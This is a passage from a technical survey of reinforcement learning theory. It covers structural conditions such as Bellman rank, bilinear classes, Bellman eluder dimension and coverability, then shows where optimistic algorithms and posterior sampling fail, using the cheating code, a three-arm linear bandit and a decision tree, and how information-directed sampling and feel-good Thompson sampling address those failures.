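When the learner observes the state, researchers usually express the structural condition in terms of Bellman residuals. Let Q be a candidate Q-function and π_Q the policy that always takes the action Q values most. The value that Q predicts for π_Q, minus the true value of π_Q, equals the sum over steps h of the average residual of Q along π_Q. For an optimistic learner, this sum bounds the regret. Low regret therefore depends on whether a Q with small average residuals along past policies also has small ones along π_Q.

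Jiang and colleagues introduced the *Bellman rank* in 2017. It is the smallest d such that, for all candidates Q and Q′ and each step h, the average residual of Q under the policy of Q′ is an inner product ⟨W_h(Q), X_h(Q′)⟩ of d-dimensional vectors. In a problem with S states and A actions, X_h(Q′) can list how often the policy of Q′ visits each state-action pair at step h, and W_h(Q) can list the residuals of Q at those pairs, so d is at most SA.

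*Bilinear Classes* (2021), by Du, Kakade and colleagues, extends this to hypotheses g that can be either models or value functions. Let g\* be the true hypothesis, and let o_h be the transition at step h (state, action, reward and next state). A problem belongs to a bilinear class of dimension d if there are d-dimensional vectors W_h(g) and X_h(g) such that, for all hypotheses g and g′,

|average residual of g along π_g at step h| ≤ |⟨W_h(g) − W_h(g\*), X_h(g)⟩|

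|E[ ℓ_g(o_h, g′) ]| = |⟨W_h(g′) − W_h(g\*), X_h(g)⟩|

Here ℓ_g is an error measure that the learner can compute from data. To collect the data, the learner follows π_g up to step h and then chooses one action by an *estimation policy*, which is either π_g or a uniformly random choice. The inequality relates the regret of playing π_g to an inner product. The equation lets the learner use data from one policy to test every hypothesis in the class. The learner needs to know ℓ_g but not W or X.

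For example, suppose the true dynamics are a mixture of d known simulators in unknown proportions. Then W_h(g) is the vector of proportions under g. Each round tests the surviving hypotheses in one direction X_h, and there are only d independent directions, so the argument is the same as for LinUCB.

The framework covers these linear mixtures, Bellman-complete linear classes, and problems in which both Q\* and the optimal state value V\* are linear in known features. Weisz and colleagues proved that learning can take exponentially many episodes if only Q\* is linear.

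### Bellman eluder dimension

*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) applies the eluder idea directly to residuals, without the inner product. Each policy induces a distribution over state-action pairs at step h. This distribution is *independent* of earlier ones at scale ε if some candidate Q has average residuals whose squares sum to at most ε² over the earlier distributions, but an average residual above ε in absolute value under the new one. The *Bellman eluder dimension* is the length of the longest sequence of distributions, all at the same step h, in which each is independent of its predecessors at a common scale of at least ε. A second version uses single state-action pairs instead of policy-induced distributions.

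The Bellman eluder dimension is small whenever the Bellman rank is small, up to a logarithmic factor. Under Bellman completeness, it is also small whenever the value class has a small eluder dimension. For any m, Jin and colleagues constructed a problem where it is at most 5 but both other measures are at least m, so it covers more than these two cases together. Neither this framework nor the bilinear one contains the other. Bilinear classes include problems where the learner fits a model, which the Bellman eluder dimension can't handle, but they leave out general value classes with a small eluder dimension.

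GOLF, by Jin and colleagues, is the value-based counterpart of OMLE. It keeps the Q-functions that nearly satisfy Bellman's equation on the data and acts greedily on the one that predicts the highest value at the start. Its regret is of order H√(dT·log|𝒬|), up to logarithmic factors, where 𝒬 is the class of candidate Q-functions and d is the Bellman eluder dimension.

The confidence set must correct for noise that likelihood handles automatically. The squared difference between Q_h(s,a) and the observed target r + max_{a′} Q_{h+1}(s′,a′) includes both the squared residual and noise from the random next state. GOLF removes this noise by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets. This works if the class contains the true backup of Q, which Bellman completeness guarantees. Without completeness, a learner can average over repeated runs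 of the same policy, but its regret then grows with a larger exponent in T.

Model-based learners require only realizability, but realizability of a model is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because a model class 𝓜 that contains the true model also supplies a suitable value class. The optimal Q-functions of the models in 𝓜 are the candidates, and a set of at most |𝓜|² additional functions contains all the Bellman backups that GOLF requires.

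The measure is also useful outside optimistic decision rules. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses it for posterior sampling in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's preferences replace a reward signal.

### Coverability

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a condition that depends on the environment and the policies rather than on how residuals factor. Let d_h^π(s,a) be the probability that policy π visits the pair (s,a) at step h. *Coverability* is

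C_cov = min over distributions μ_1, …, μ_H of max over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s,a) / μ_h(s,a)

The coverability coefficient C_cov is small if one fixed distribution per step gives enough weight to every state-action pair that any policy can reach. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution. Under Bellman completeness, GOLF has regret of order H√(C_cov·T·log|𝒬|), up to logarithmic factors. Xie and colleagues changed only the analysis of the algorithm, and they showed that neither Bellman rank nor the Bellman eluder dimension gives the best bound for such problems.

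The main example is the block Markov decision process, in which the learner sees a rich observation, such as a video frame, that identifies one of a few underlying states. With 10 underlying states and 4 actions, C_cov is at most 40, no matter how many different frames there are.

The distribution has to cover *all* policies. A distribution that covers only the best policy always exists, because that policy induces one, so its existence can't make exploration easier.

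In a contextual bandit with random contexts, C_cov is at most A, which gives GOLF regret of order √(A·T·log|𝒬|) up to logarithmic factors. In the earlier example of 10,000 contexts, optimism lost about 5,700 even when contexts were random, because that learner took the highest prediction for each action *separately in each context* and so could follow a different eccentric function every time. GOLF avoids this by choosing one function before it sees the context. Following an eccentric function adds 0.9 to the regret with probability 1/10,000 in a given round, or at most 0.9 in expectation over the whole run. This guarantee relies on a fixed distribution of contexts, so it does not extend to contexts that an adversary picks.

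### Hidden states and weakly revealing observations

In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the learner sees an observation whose distribution depends on the state, but never the state itself. A good policy may therefore have to remember everything that has happened so far. The lock is a POMDP in which the observations contain no information until the last step.

Liu, Chung and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the *emission matrix*, which has one column per hidden state listing the probability of each observation in that state. A POMDP is *α-weakly revealing* if the S-th largest singular value of this matrix is at least α at every step. Different mixtures of hidden states then produce measurably different observations. With two hidden states and a sensor that reports the right one with probability q ≥ 1/2, α is 2q − 1. A sensor that is right 60 per cent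 of the time has α = 0.2, and one that is right 51 per cent has α = 0.02.

The regret of OMLE for this class is at most √T times a polynomial in S, A, O, H, 1/α and log(T/δ). Some polynomial dependence on 1/α is unavoidable, because every algorithm needs at least on the order of min{1/(αH), A^{H−1}} episodes on some problem in the class.

If there are more hidden states than observations, one observation can't separate all mixtures of states. The *m-step* version of the condition therefore uses the next m observations, under every possible sequence of m − 1 actions. OMLE then needs extra exploration, and its bound grows with a power of A^m. On some problems, any algorithm needs on the order of A^{m−1} episodes.

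### Predictive states and B-stability

A *predictive state representation* (PSR) describes a history by the probabilities of a fixed set of possible futures, called core tests, without using hidden states. The probability of every other future is a linear function of these probabilities. The *rank* of the PSR is the number of independent predictions needed. Every POMDP with S hidden states is a PSR of rank at most S.

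Low rank alone doesn't make learning feasible, because the linear formula can turn a small error about the core tests into a large error about other futures. Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues call a PSR *γ-well-conditioned* if it amplifies errors by a factor of at most 1/γ. For such a PSR, the policies OMLE finds over K rounds are on average worse than the best policy by at most √(β/K) times a polynomial in the rank, 1/γ, A, H, log K and the number of action sequences in the core tests. The polynomial doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, so the result extends to continuous observations.

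*Partially Observable RL with B-Stability* (Chen, Bai and Mei, 2022) uses a slightly weaker condition. A PSR is *B-stable* with parameter Λ if the linear map from core-test probabilities to the probabilities of complete futures amplifies errors by at most Λ, in suitable norms. Λ is at most √S/α for m-step weakly revealing POMDPs and equals 1 for *m-step decodable* POMDPs, in which the last m observations and the actions between them determine the hidden state.

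To find a policy within ε of the best, OMLE needs about d·A·U·H²·Λ²·log N/ε² episodes, where d is the rank, U the number of core action sequences and N the covering number of the model class. The table compares the resulting bounds with those from other work, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Problem class | Bound from other work | Bound of Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| m-step α-weakly revealing POMDPs | S⁴A^{6m−4}H⁶ log N / (α⁴ε²) | S²A^m H² log N / (α²ε²) |
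| γ-well-conditioned PSRs | d²A⁵U³H⁴ log N / (γ⁴ε²) | dAU²H² log N / (γ²ε²) |
| m-step decodable POMDPs | dA^m H² log N_value / ε² | dA^m H² log N / ε² |

(N_value is the covering number of a value class, as the earlier result for decodable problems is value-based.)

Most of the improvement comes from a sharper analysis of the same algorithm. Chen and colleagues bound the squares of the errors through Hellinger distance, while the earlier proofs bound only their absolute values. For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, m = 1 and α = 0.2, the new bound for weakly revealing problems is smaller by a factor of 100 million. With ε = 0.1 and 20 observations, log N is around 6,000 and the bound is about 600 billion episodes, which is still far from practical.

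Chen and colleagues also prove nearly the same bound for a version of Estimation-to-Decisions and for a form of posterior sampling with a bonus for high value. The bound is therefore no reason to prefer OMLE's way of choosing policies to those of the other two methods.

### When the optimistic policy produces the wrong data

Estimation is *on-policy* if the learner fits its models only to episodes from the optimistic policies, and *off-policy* if it runs other policies to collect data. OMLE is on-policy when a single observation is weakly revealing, which is why its guarantee is a regret bound.

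In the m-step case, telling two hidden states apart may require a particular sequence of actions, which the optimistic policy may never take. Running π_t tests M_t's predictions about π_t, but it can leave errors in how M_t represents the hidden states undetected, and a later policy may depend on that part of the model.

Liu, Chung and colleagues therefore add random actions. In each round, the learner runs one episode for every h from 0 to H − m, following π_t for h steps and then acting uniformly at random until the episode ends. With H = 10 and m = 3, this takes eight episodes per round, and the learner never runs π_t in full. For PSRs, the learner follows π_t for part of the episode, takes one random action, and then tries each core action sequence in turn.

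The √T-type guarantees in these cases apply to the policies π_t, which the learner computes but does not run. The learner's own regret generally grows linearly in T because it never stops acting at random. Exploring for a while and then committing to the policy it has found reduces regret only to order T^{2/3}.

The same distinction exists for Bellman rank. The definition above, called Q-type, averages the residual of Q over the states that π_{Q′} reaches and the actions it takes there. The V-type definition uses the same states but takes the actions from π_Q. Data from π_{Q′} can't estimate this average for every Q, because they lack the actions that other candidates would take. The learner instead takes a random action at step h, keeps the cases where it matches π_Q's action, and multiplies by the number of actions, A, to compensate for the discarded cases.

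This costs a factor of A in the number of episodes, and it is useless when there are infinitely many actions, as in many control problems. Jin and colleagues proved no regret bound for their V-type algorithms because of these random actions. V-type rank is still worth having, since some partially observable problems have a small V-type rank and a large Q-type rank. (For linear classes with Bellman completeness, it can be the other way round.)

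Some of this random exploration is needed only for the proofs. Block Markov decision processes have small V-type rank, which suggests exploring with random actions. But they also have small coverability, so under Bellman completeness GOLF achieves √T regret on them with on-policy data alone.

In m-step weakly revealing problems, the difficulty comes from the optimistic rule itself, because it never plays a policy just for the information it provides. OMLE handles these problems because its designer knows m, or the core tests, and adds informative experiments by hand. These experiments follow a fixed schedule, regardless of what the learner already knows or how much reward each experiment gives up.

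## Problems where informative decisions pay badly

The optimistic learner explored too much in the contextual bandit with 10,000 contexts. It explores too little when trying a decision already known to be poor is the way to find the best of the good decisions with the least loss of reward. Avoiding poor decisions usually increases total reward, but in these problems it lowers the total.

### The cheating code

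*Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020) describes a bandit of this kind called the cheating code, inspired by earlier work of Amin and colleagues. A simple version has A ordinary arms, where A is a power of 2, and log₂A cheating arms. The ordinary arms have mean rewards between 1/2 and 1. One of them is the best, and the class places no other restriction on them. The cheating arms encode the number of the best arm in binary. Cheating arm i has mean reward 0 if the i-th digit is 1, and 1/2 if it is 0.

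Suppose A = 1,024, so there are ten cheating arms, T = 1,000,000, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1/2. A learner could pull each cheating arm 70 times, read the code, and play the arm it identifies from then on. The 700 pulls add at most 700 to the regret. The learner has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of misreading any of the ten digits, and a misread code adds at most half a unit of regret per round afterwards, so misreading adds at most about 72 to the expected regret. The total expected regret is below 800.

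An optimistic learner never pulls a cheating arm, because the upper bound for such an arm is at most 1/2 whatever the data, while every function in the class assigns some ordinary arm a reward above 1/2. The learner is therefore left with an unstructured bandit of 1,024 arms, where any algorithm's worst-case regret is at least of order √(AT), or 32,000 here, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of ordinary arms adds one cheating arm and 70 pulls for the first learner, but raises √(AT) by 41 per cent.

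Changing the confidence set doesn't help, since no function in the class makes a cheating arm the best. For the same reason, posterior sampling never chooses the cheating arms, even if its prior is correct. The cheating arms also don't make the eluder dimension small, because it depends on the worst order of decisions, which doesn't include them.

In Jun and Zhang's version, the best arm has reward 1 and the other ordinary arms have reward 1 − ε. For each of these other arms, the class also contains a function that gives it reward 1 + ε. The cheating arms have reward 0 or Λ, with Λ at most 1/2. With K arms in total, the regret bound for optimistic algorithms is of order (K/ε)·log T. When ε is small enough compared with Λ², an algorithm that uses the cheating arms well has regret of order (log K/Λ²)·log T. The ratio of the first quantity to the second grows without limit as ε shrinks.

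### A linear bandit with three arms

The cheating code is an artificial problem, and one might hope that optimism is safe in more natural classes. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found the same failure in a linear bandit with three arms in two dimensions. One instance has the arms

x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0, 1), x₃ = (1 − ε, 2ε)

for a small ε > 0. The mean reward of an arm is its inner product with an unknown vector θ, and the noise is normal with variance 1. The true θ is (1, 0), so the three arms pay 1, 0 and 1 − ε.

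A good learner plays x₁ in nearly every round. This determines the first coordinate of θ almost exactly but gives no information about the second coordinate, v. If v were above 1/2, x₃ would be the best arm, because its reward would be 1 − ε + 2εv, which is more than 1. So the learner has to play x₂ or x₃ to rule out the alternative θ′ = (1, 1/2), or one with v just above 1/2.

With this noise, pulling an arm whose mean differs by δ between two models adds δ²/2 to their expected log-likelihood ratio. The mean of x₂ differs by 1/2 between θ and θ′, and the mean of x₃ differs by ε. After n₂ pulls of x₂ and n₃ pulls of x₃, the expected log-likelihood ratio is therefore n₂/8 + ε²n₃/2.

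This quantity has to reach about log T. Suppose it stopped at half of that. If θ′ were true, the data would then look like data from θ with probability of roughly 1/√T, and the learner would go on playing x₁ for the rest of the run. Its expected loss would be of order √T for a fixed gap between the arms. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every instance can't allow this. Multiplying by 8 gives the requirement

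n₂ + 4ε²·n₃ ≥ 8 log T

Each pull of x₂ adds 1 to the regret and 1 to the left side. Each pull of x₃ adds only ε to the regret, but it adds only 4ε² to the left side, so x₃ incurs 1/(4ε) regret per unit of information. When ε is below 1/4, x₂ incurs less regret per unit. Meeting the requirement with x₂ alone incurs 8 log T regret, compared with (2/ε)·log T for x₃ alone. For ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000,000, these are about 111 and 2,763.

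### What the optimistic learner does instead

The information collected so far is I = n₂ + 4ε²·n₃. With about the tightest confidence set that theory allows, the learner's uncertainty about v is √(2 log T / I). This is also roughly the upper bound on the mean reward of x₂, which equals v. This bound falls to 1 when I reaches 2 log T. After that, the learner stops playing x₂ because x₁ is better even if x₂ is as good as the evidence allows.

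But the upper bound for x₃ is about 1 − ε + 2ε·√(2 log T / I), which stays above 1 until the information I reaches 8 log T. The missing 6 log T has to come from pulling x₃, which adds (1.5/ε)·log T of regret. For ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the total regret is about 2,100, or 19 times the minimum implied by the requirement. Most of it comes from about 207,000 pulls of x₃, which is almost as good as the best arm.

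In this instance, a learner with a wide enough confidence set would play x₂ more and might collect enough information by accident. The proof rules this out by tilting x₃ further, to (1 − ε, 8αε), where α is the constant in the learner's confidence set. An optimistic learner then plays x₂ at most about 4α·log T times. The best allocation plays it 128α²·log T times, so the optimistic learner's regret is of order (log T)/ε, while the optimal regret stays at 128α²·log T however small ε is.

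Posterior sampling fails in the same way. It plays x₂ only when it draws a θ under which x₂ is better than x₁, and such draws are very rare once I is of order log T.

These results are compatible with the worst-case guarantees for optimism. Playing x₃ in every round gives regret of only εT, so a very small ε does little harm. Over a million rounds, the optimistic learner's regret is largest when ε is around 0.0046, where it reaches about 4,600, in line with √(T log T). For some other values of θ, every algorithm has regret of order √T with these three arms. Optimism is therefore still nearly optimal in the worst case, and it is suboptimal only in the constant multiplying log T on a fixed instance.

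Lattimore and Szepesvári also worked out the optimal factor for every finite set of arms with a unique best arm x\*. Let G be the sum of n_x·x xᵀ over all arms, where n_x is the expected number of pulls of x. For each suboptimal arm x with gap Δ_x, the learner needs

(x − x\*)ᵀ G⁻¹ (x − x\*) ≤ Δ_x² / (2 log T)

as T grows. The left side is the squared uncertainty about the gap, as in LinUCB. The cheapest set of pulls that satisfies all these constraints gives the lower bound on regret.

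An algorithm in the same paper attains the bound. The learner first plays a small set of arms that spans the space, about √(log T) times each, and estimates the gaps. It then computes and follows the allocation that would gather enough information with the least regret if those estimates were correct. If later data contradict the estimates, it discards everything and runs UCB. Lattimore and Szepesvári call this strategy "extraordinarily naive" and regard it as a proof that the bound is attainable rather than a practical method.

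### When the information costs more than it is worth

The optimal factor describes very long runs, and a learner that aims for it can do badly in shorter ones. In the three-arm instance with ε = 0.001 and T = 10,000, such a learner loses 8 log T, or about 74, getting the required information from x₂. The optimistic learner loses about 18 on x₂ and at most εT = 10 on x₃. By the same estimates, the optimistic learner has the smaller total loss for at least the first 67,000 rounds.

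Jun and Zhang considered an extreme case of this, in which an oracle knows the true instance and still pulls the informative arms as often as the asymptotic theory requires. If x₃ is (1 − ε, αε), this takes 2α²·log T pulls of x₂. For α near √T, this exceeds T, so the oracle plays the worthless arm x₂ throughout and has linear regret. In this example ε has to be below 1/α², or about 1/T, so the difference between x₁ and x₃ adds up to less than one unit of reward over the entire run.

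As far as Jun and Zhang knew in 2020, all asymptotically optimal algorithms shared this weakness, because none of them had a way to avoid the informative arm when T is small. They cite an experiment by Hao and colleagues in which such an algorithm did worse than an optimistic one for about the first 2,000 rounds. They constructed an algorithm for the cheating code that achieves the better of the two guarantees, but left the general case open.

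So it is sometimes right to ignore an informative decision with low reward, as optimism does. The weakness of optimism is that it ignores such a decision no matter how long the horizon is or how little reward is lost by choosing it.

### Following the pessimistic hypothesis

One way to buy information deliberately is to find the hypothesis that fits the data best and pull the arms that would separate it from its rivals. This can get stuck, as an example from Jun and Zhang illustrates. There are three hypotheses about the mean rewards of five arms:

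| Hypothesis | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | **1.00** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.98 | **0.99** | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0.97 | 0.97 | **0.98** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose f₃ is true but early noise makes f₂ fit best. The learner pulls arm 4 to check whether the more promising f₁ is true instead. This rules out f₁, but arm 4 gives a reward of 0.25 under both f₂ and f₃, so pulling it more can't correct the mistake. Most asymptotically optimal algorithms avoid this problem by forced sampling, pulling every arm now and then regardless of the data. When there are many arms, this wastes many pulls.

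Jun and Zhang's algorithm, CROP, follows the *least* promising plausible hypothesis instead, here f₃. It pulls arm 5, which separates f₃ from both of the others. If f₃ is true, the rivals drop out and the learner can play arm 3. If f₃ is false, f₃ itself drops out and the learner moves on to f₂. (The full algorithm has further rules for cases where the chosen arms can't eliminate the optimistic hypotheses, or where plausible hypotheses disagree about which arms are informative.)

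For a finite class, the factor in front of log T in CROP's regret is optimal up to a constant. The regret also stops growing on instances where playing the best arm is informative enough. On a cheating code with 2^d arms, CROP's regret is of order d²·log T, while forced sampling could at best give a bound of order 2^d + d·log T.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy proposed a more general answer, *information-directed sampling* (IDS), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014). Like posterior sampling, IDS keeps a posterior distribution over models. In each round it plays the distribution p over decisions that minimises the *information ratio*

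Ψ(p) = (expected regret of p in this round)² / (expected information about the best decision)

The denominator is the mutual information between the best decision and the next observation, which is the expected drop in the entropy of the learner's beliefs about which decision is best. A decision with high regret can have a low ratio if it is informative enough.

The square leads directly to a regret bound. If the ratio is at most Ψ̄ in every round, the expected regret in a round is at most √(Ψ̄·g), where g is the information gained in that round. The total information gained can't exceed the initial entropy ℋ of the best decision, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the total expected regret over T rounds is at most √(Ψ̄·ℋ·T).

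The cheating code illustrates how the ratio works. Suppose there is no noise, the best of the 1,024 ordinary arms has reward 1 and the others 1/2, and each is equally likely to be the best. The entropy is log 1,024, or about 6.93. Pulling an ordinary arm has an expected regret of 0.50 and gives only 0.0077 units of information, because the arm is almost certainly not the best, so the ratio is about 32. Pulling a cheating arm has a higher expected regret, 0.75, but gives log 2, or 0.69 units, so the ratio is 0.81. IDS therefore starts with the cheating arms. Once only eight candidates remain, the ratio for pulling one of them is down to 0.51, and IDS switches to the ordinary arms.

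IDS counts only information about the best decision. Russo and Van Roy also consider a variant that counts information about all the unknown parameters, and they note that it could give up reward to learn facts irrelevant to the decision.

Posterior sampling also plays some distribution over decisions, so its ratio can't be lower than the minimum that IDS finds. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses this to extend several regret bounds from posterior sampling to IDS, and adds that IDS often performs better, sometimes by a large margin. The bounds don't capture this margin because they hold for both methods.

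IDS in this form needs a prior. For linear bandits, *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020), by Kirschner and colleagues, replaces the posterior quantities with estimated gaps and a measure of information based on confidence sets. The algorithm attains Lattimore and Szepesvári's optimal factor and keeps worst-case regret of order d√T·log T. It handles the three-arm example directly, but the measure of information must be chosen carefully. Bian and Tan (2024), in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, recall an earlier finding by Kirschner and colleagues that, under a simpler measure, the single arm with the lowest ratio is the arm UCB would choose.

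### Simulations on the three-arm instance

Bian and Tan compared LinIMED, their own family of algorithms, with LinUCB, posterior sampling and Kirschner and colleagues' version of IDS on the instance with arms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1 − ε, 2ε). They used ε = 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, a million rounds and ten runs per algorithm.

LinIMED gives each arm an index and plays the arm with the lowest. For an arm with estimated gap Δ̂ and confidence width w, the index is

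Δ̂²/w² + log(1/w²)

with a separate rule for the arm that currently looks best. The first term resembles the information ratio. The second is large for arms whose payoff the learner already knows well. In the three-arm instance, this soon applies to x₃, whose payoff hardly depends on v, while the payoff of x₂ stays uncertain for longer. LinIMED therefore keeps going back to x₂ after an optimistic learner would have stopped.

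All three versions of LinIMED had much lower regret than LinUCB and posterior sampling, and the third version had about the same regret as IDS. The third version's advantage was already clear at ε = 0.02, so the effect doesn't require an extremely small ε. Bian and Tan tuned the confidence width separately for each algorithm and reported the best setting, so a badly chosen width alone is unlikely to explain LinUCB's higher regret.

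The noise in these simulations had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, which divides the information requirement by 100. In theory, one or two pulls of x₂ are then enough, and even a learner without x₂ would lose only about 28 at ε = 0.01. Before tuning, the confidence sets in the experiment were much wider than this calculation assumes, with a squared width parameter that reaches about 5.4 by the end of the run, compared with 0.28 in the asymptotic theory. The simulations are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the size of the gap between the algorithms depends heavily on settings like the noise level and confidence width. Bian and Tan prove worst-case bounds for LinIMED of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, which don't explain its advantage on this instance.

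### A decision tree that defeats posterior sampling

In reinforcement learning, the same problem can make posterior sampling take a number of episodes exponential in the horizon H. Foster and colleagues proved this with a class of deterministic decision processes in their paper on model-free learning.

Each process has two actions. From the starting state, one action leads to the root of a binary tree, where the learner goes left or right at every step until it reaches one of N = 2^{H−2} leaves. One leaf, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The models in the class differ in which leaf is the goal. The other action at the start leads to a dead end with no reward, but each possible goal has a different dead end, so the learner can tell where the goal is from the state it lands in.

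Every model has a reward of 1 in the tree, so no model's best policy goes to the dead end. Posterior sampling therefore never goes there and searches the leaves one by one. With H = 12 there are 1,024 leaves, and the learner fails about 512 times on average before it finds the goal, whereas a learner that visits the dead end once gives up a reward of 1 on that visit.

Foster and colleagues state that posterior sampling has regret at least of order min{S, 2^{Ω(H)}}, where S is the number of states and 2^{Ω(H)} means exponential in H. On the same class, their optimistic version of Estimation-to-Decisions, which can give the dead end a small probability, has regret at most of order √(T·log S), up to logarithmic factors. This bound is sometimes the larger of the two. For H = 12 and a million episodes, √(T·log S) is about 2,800, which is more than posterior sampling actually loses. For H = 42,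 there are about a trillion leaves, so posterior sampling would lose in nearly all of the million episodes, while √(T·log S) is only about 5,400.

The failure comes from the step that turns the estimate into a policy, not from estimation. Both methods can use the same estimator, whose total error is of order log S. Adding a bonus for models with high value would not help, because the best achievable value is 1 under every model in the class. An optimistic decision rule would also search leaf by leaf. To avoid that search, the method must be able to choose a policy that is optimal under none of the models.

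### When only a costly decision gives feedback

In all of these examples, the learner at least sees the reward of whatever it plays. In *partial monitoring* problems it may not, and Lattimore and Szepesvári mention these problems as a well-known case where optimism fails.

For example, suppose that one of two decisions, A and B, has an average reward of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The learner doesn't know which is better and never sees these rewards. A third decision, the test, gives no reward but reveals which is better. An optimistic learner assigns an upper bound of 0.6 to both A and B, and 0 to the test. If it breaks ties in favour of A, it plays A in every round, because it observes nothing that would change these bounds. When B is better, it loses 0.2 per round, or 200,000 over a million rounds. Posterior sampling that starts with even odds on A and B picks the worse one half of the time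 and loses 100,000 on average. Testing once and then playing the better decision loses 0.6 in total.

The optimism inequality still holds in this problem, but the confidence set's width stays at 0.2 because playing A or B produces no data. The three-arm linear bandit is a milder case, because x₃ has a small component along x₂, so playing it slowly supplies the missing information. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that an algorithm that never explores some direction of a linear bandit has linear regret on some instance.

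Even a learner that chooses its tests sensibly has higher regret in such problems than in a bandit. Suppose A and B differ by Δ, and each test gives a noisy reading of the difference, with a standard deviation of 1. Finding the better decision takes about 1/Δ² tests, each adding a roughly constant amount of regret, while guessing adds about ΔT/2 on average. These two amounts are of the same order when Δ is about T^{−1/3}, which makes the worst-case regret of order T^{2/3}. For a million rounds, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

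## Putting optimism into the estimator

Posterior sampling failed on the decision tree because of how it turns beliefs into a policy, but the beliefs themselves are also a weakness. If the true model starts with little weight, the learner may take very long to collect the data that would raise that weight. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with N models and two actions where regret is still linear after N rounds. To remedy this, the paper adds a bonus for models with a high best value.

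### When the true model starts with little weight

One such example has 10,000 models, two arms and no noise. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1/2 under every model. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 under one model, M⁺, and a different reward below 1/2 under each of the others. Suppose M⁺ is true and the prior is uniform.

In each round, the learner draws M⁺ with probability 1/10,000. If it draws any other model, it plays arm 1 and receives 1/2. Every model predicts this reward, so the weights stay the same. On average, the learner takes 10,000 rounds to try arm 2 for the first time. Its expected regret over T = 10,000 rounds is about 3,160, whereas SquareCB achieves regret of order √(A·T·log|𝓕|), which is 429 here. An optimistic decision rule would play arm 2 in the first round.

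This is consistent with the Bayesian guarantee for posterior sampling. If the true model were drawn from the uniform prior, it would be M⁺ with probability only 1 in 10,000, and the average regret would be below 1. A worst-case guarantee must also hold when M⁺ is the true model.

### Weights with a bonus

Feel-good Thompson sampling keeps the sampling step and changes the weights. With a uniform prior, the weight of model M before round t is

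μ_t(M) ∝ exp( −κ · Σ_{i<t} [ (f^M(π_i) − r_i)² − γ⁻¹ · f^M(π_M) ] )

where κ is a learning rate. Without the last term, these are ordinary posterior weights for normally distributed noise, if κ matches the noise level. The bonus γ⁻¹·f^M(π_M) counts once for every past round. (In a contextual bandit, it uses the model's best value in that round's context.)

The table compares three models after 20 rounds, with κ = 1 and γ = 10:

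| Model | Best value | Total squared error | Weight without bonus | Total bonus | Weight with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 0.5 | 5.0 | 46% | 1.0 | 33% |
| M₂ | 0.7 | 5.2 | 37% | 1.4 | 40% |
| M₃ | 0.9 | 6.0 | 17% | 1.8 | 27% |

M₁ fits the data best, but M₂ now has the largest weight. The bonus gives M₃ an advantage of 0.04 per round over M₁. If M₁ is true, M₃'s weight can keep growing relative to M₁'s only while M₃'s predictions at the decisions played are off by less than about 0.2, since 0.2² = 0.04. The bonus therefore favours promising models that the learner has hardly tested, but data can still rule them out.

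In the example with 10,000 models, with κ = 1 and γ = √(AT/log|𝓕|) ≈ 47, the weight of M⁺ relative to every other model grows by about 1.1 per cent per round, even if the learner plays only arm 1. Its share of the total weight reaches one half within about 860 rounds, and expected regret over the whole run is at most about 430.

The bonus also increases regret when arm 2's reward is in fact 0, because M⁺ regains weight whenever the learner goes a while without trying arm 2. The learner then tries arm 2 about 100 times in 10,000 rounds, which adds about 50 to its regret.

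### Optimistic estimation error

Foster and colleagues turned this idea into a general requirement on estimators. In each round, the estimator outputs a distribution μ_t over models. For a divergence D, its *optimistic estimation error* is

OptEst = Σ_t E_{π_t~p_t} E_{M̂~μ_t} [ D^{π_t}(M̂ ‖ M\*) + γ⁻¹ · ( f^{M\*}(π_{M\*}) − f^{M̂}(π_{M̂}) ) ]

The first term measures how wrong the estimated model is at the decision played. The second is the amount by which the model's best value falls short of the true best value, divided by γ. If the estimator overestimates the best achievable value, the second term is negative and offsets some of the first.

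For squared error, the feel-good weights are the standard exponential weights for a loss equal to the squared prediction error minus the bonus. Averaged over the noise, the loss of a model M̂ minus the loss of M\* equals the expression in square brackets. A guarantee that exponential weights do nearly as well as the best model in hindsight therefore bounds OptEst.

For contextual bandits, this bound is of order log|𝓕| + √(T·log|𝓕|)/γ in expectation. The first term is the usual bound for estimation under squared error. The second term comes from the bonus, which lacks the curvature that makes squared error easy to learn from. This term shrinks as γ grows.

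### E2D.Opt and its regret bound

Plain Estimation-to-Decisions starts from a single estimated model M̂. It plays the distribution p that solves the min-max problem

dec_γ(𝓜, M̂) = min_p max_{M∈𝓜} E_{π~p} [ f^M(π_M) − f^M(π) − γ · D^π(M̂ ‖ M) ]

The maximum is over every model that might be true. The value is large only if, for some model, p has high regret and p's decisions would not distinguish that model from M̂. The Decision-Estimation Coefficient is the largest value over all estimates M̂. For A unrelated actions and squared error, inverse gap weighting solves this problem. Regret is at most the coefficient times T, plus γ times the total estimation error.

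The *optimistic DEC* replaces the best value under M with the best value under the estimate:

o-dec_γ(𝓜, μ) = min_p max_{M∈𝓜} E_{π~p} E_{M̂~μ} [ f^{M̂}(π_{M̂}) − f^M(π) − γ · D^π(M̂ ‖ M) ]

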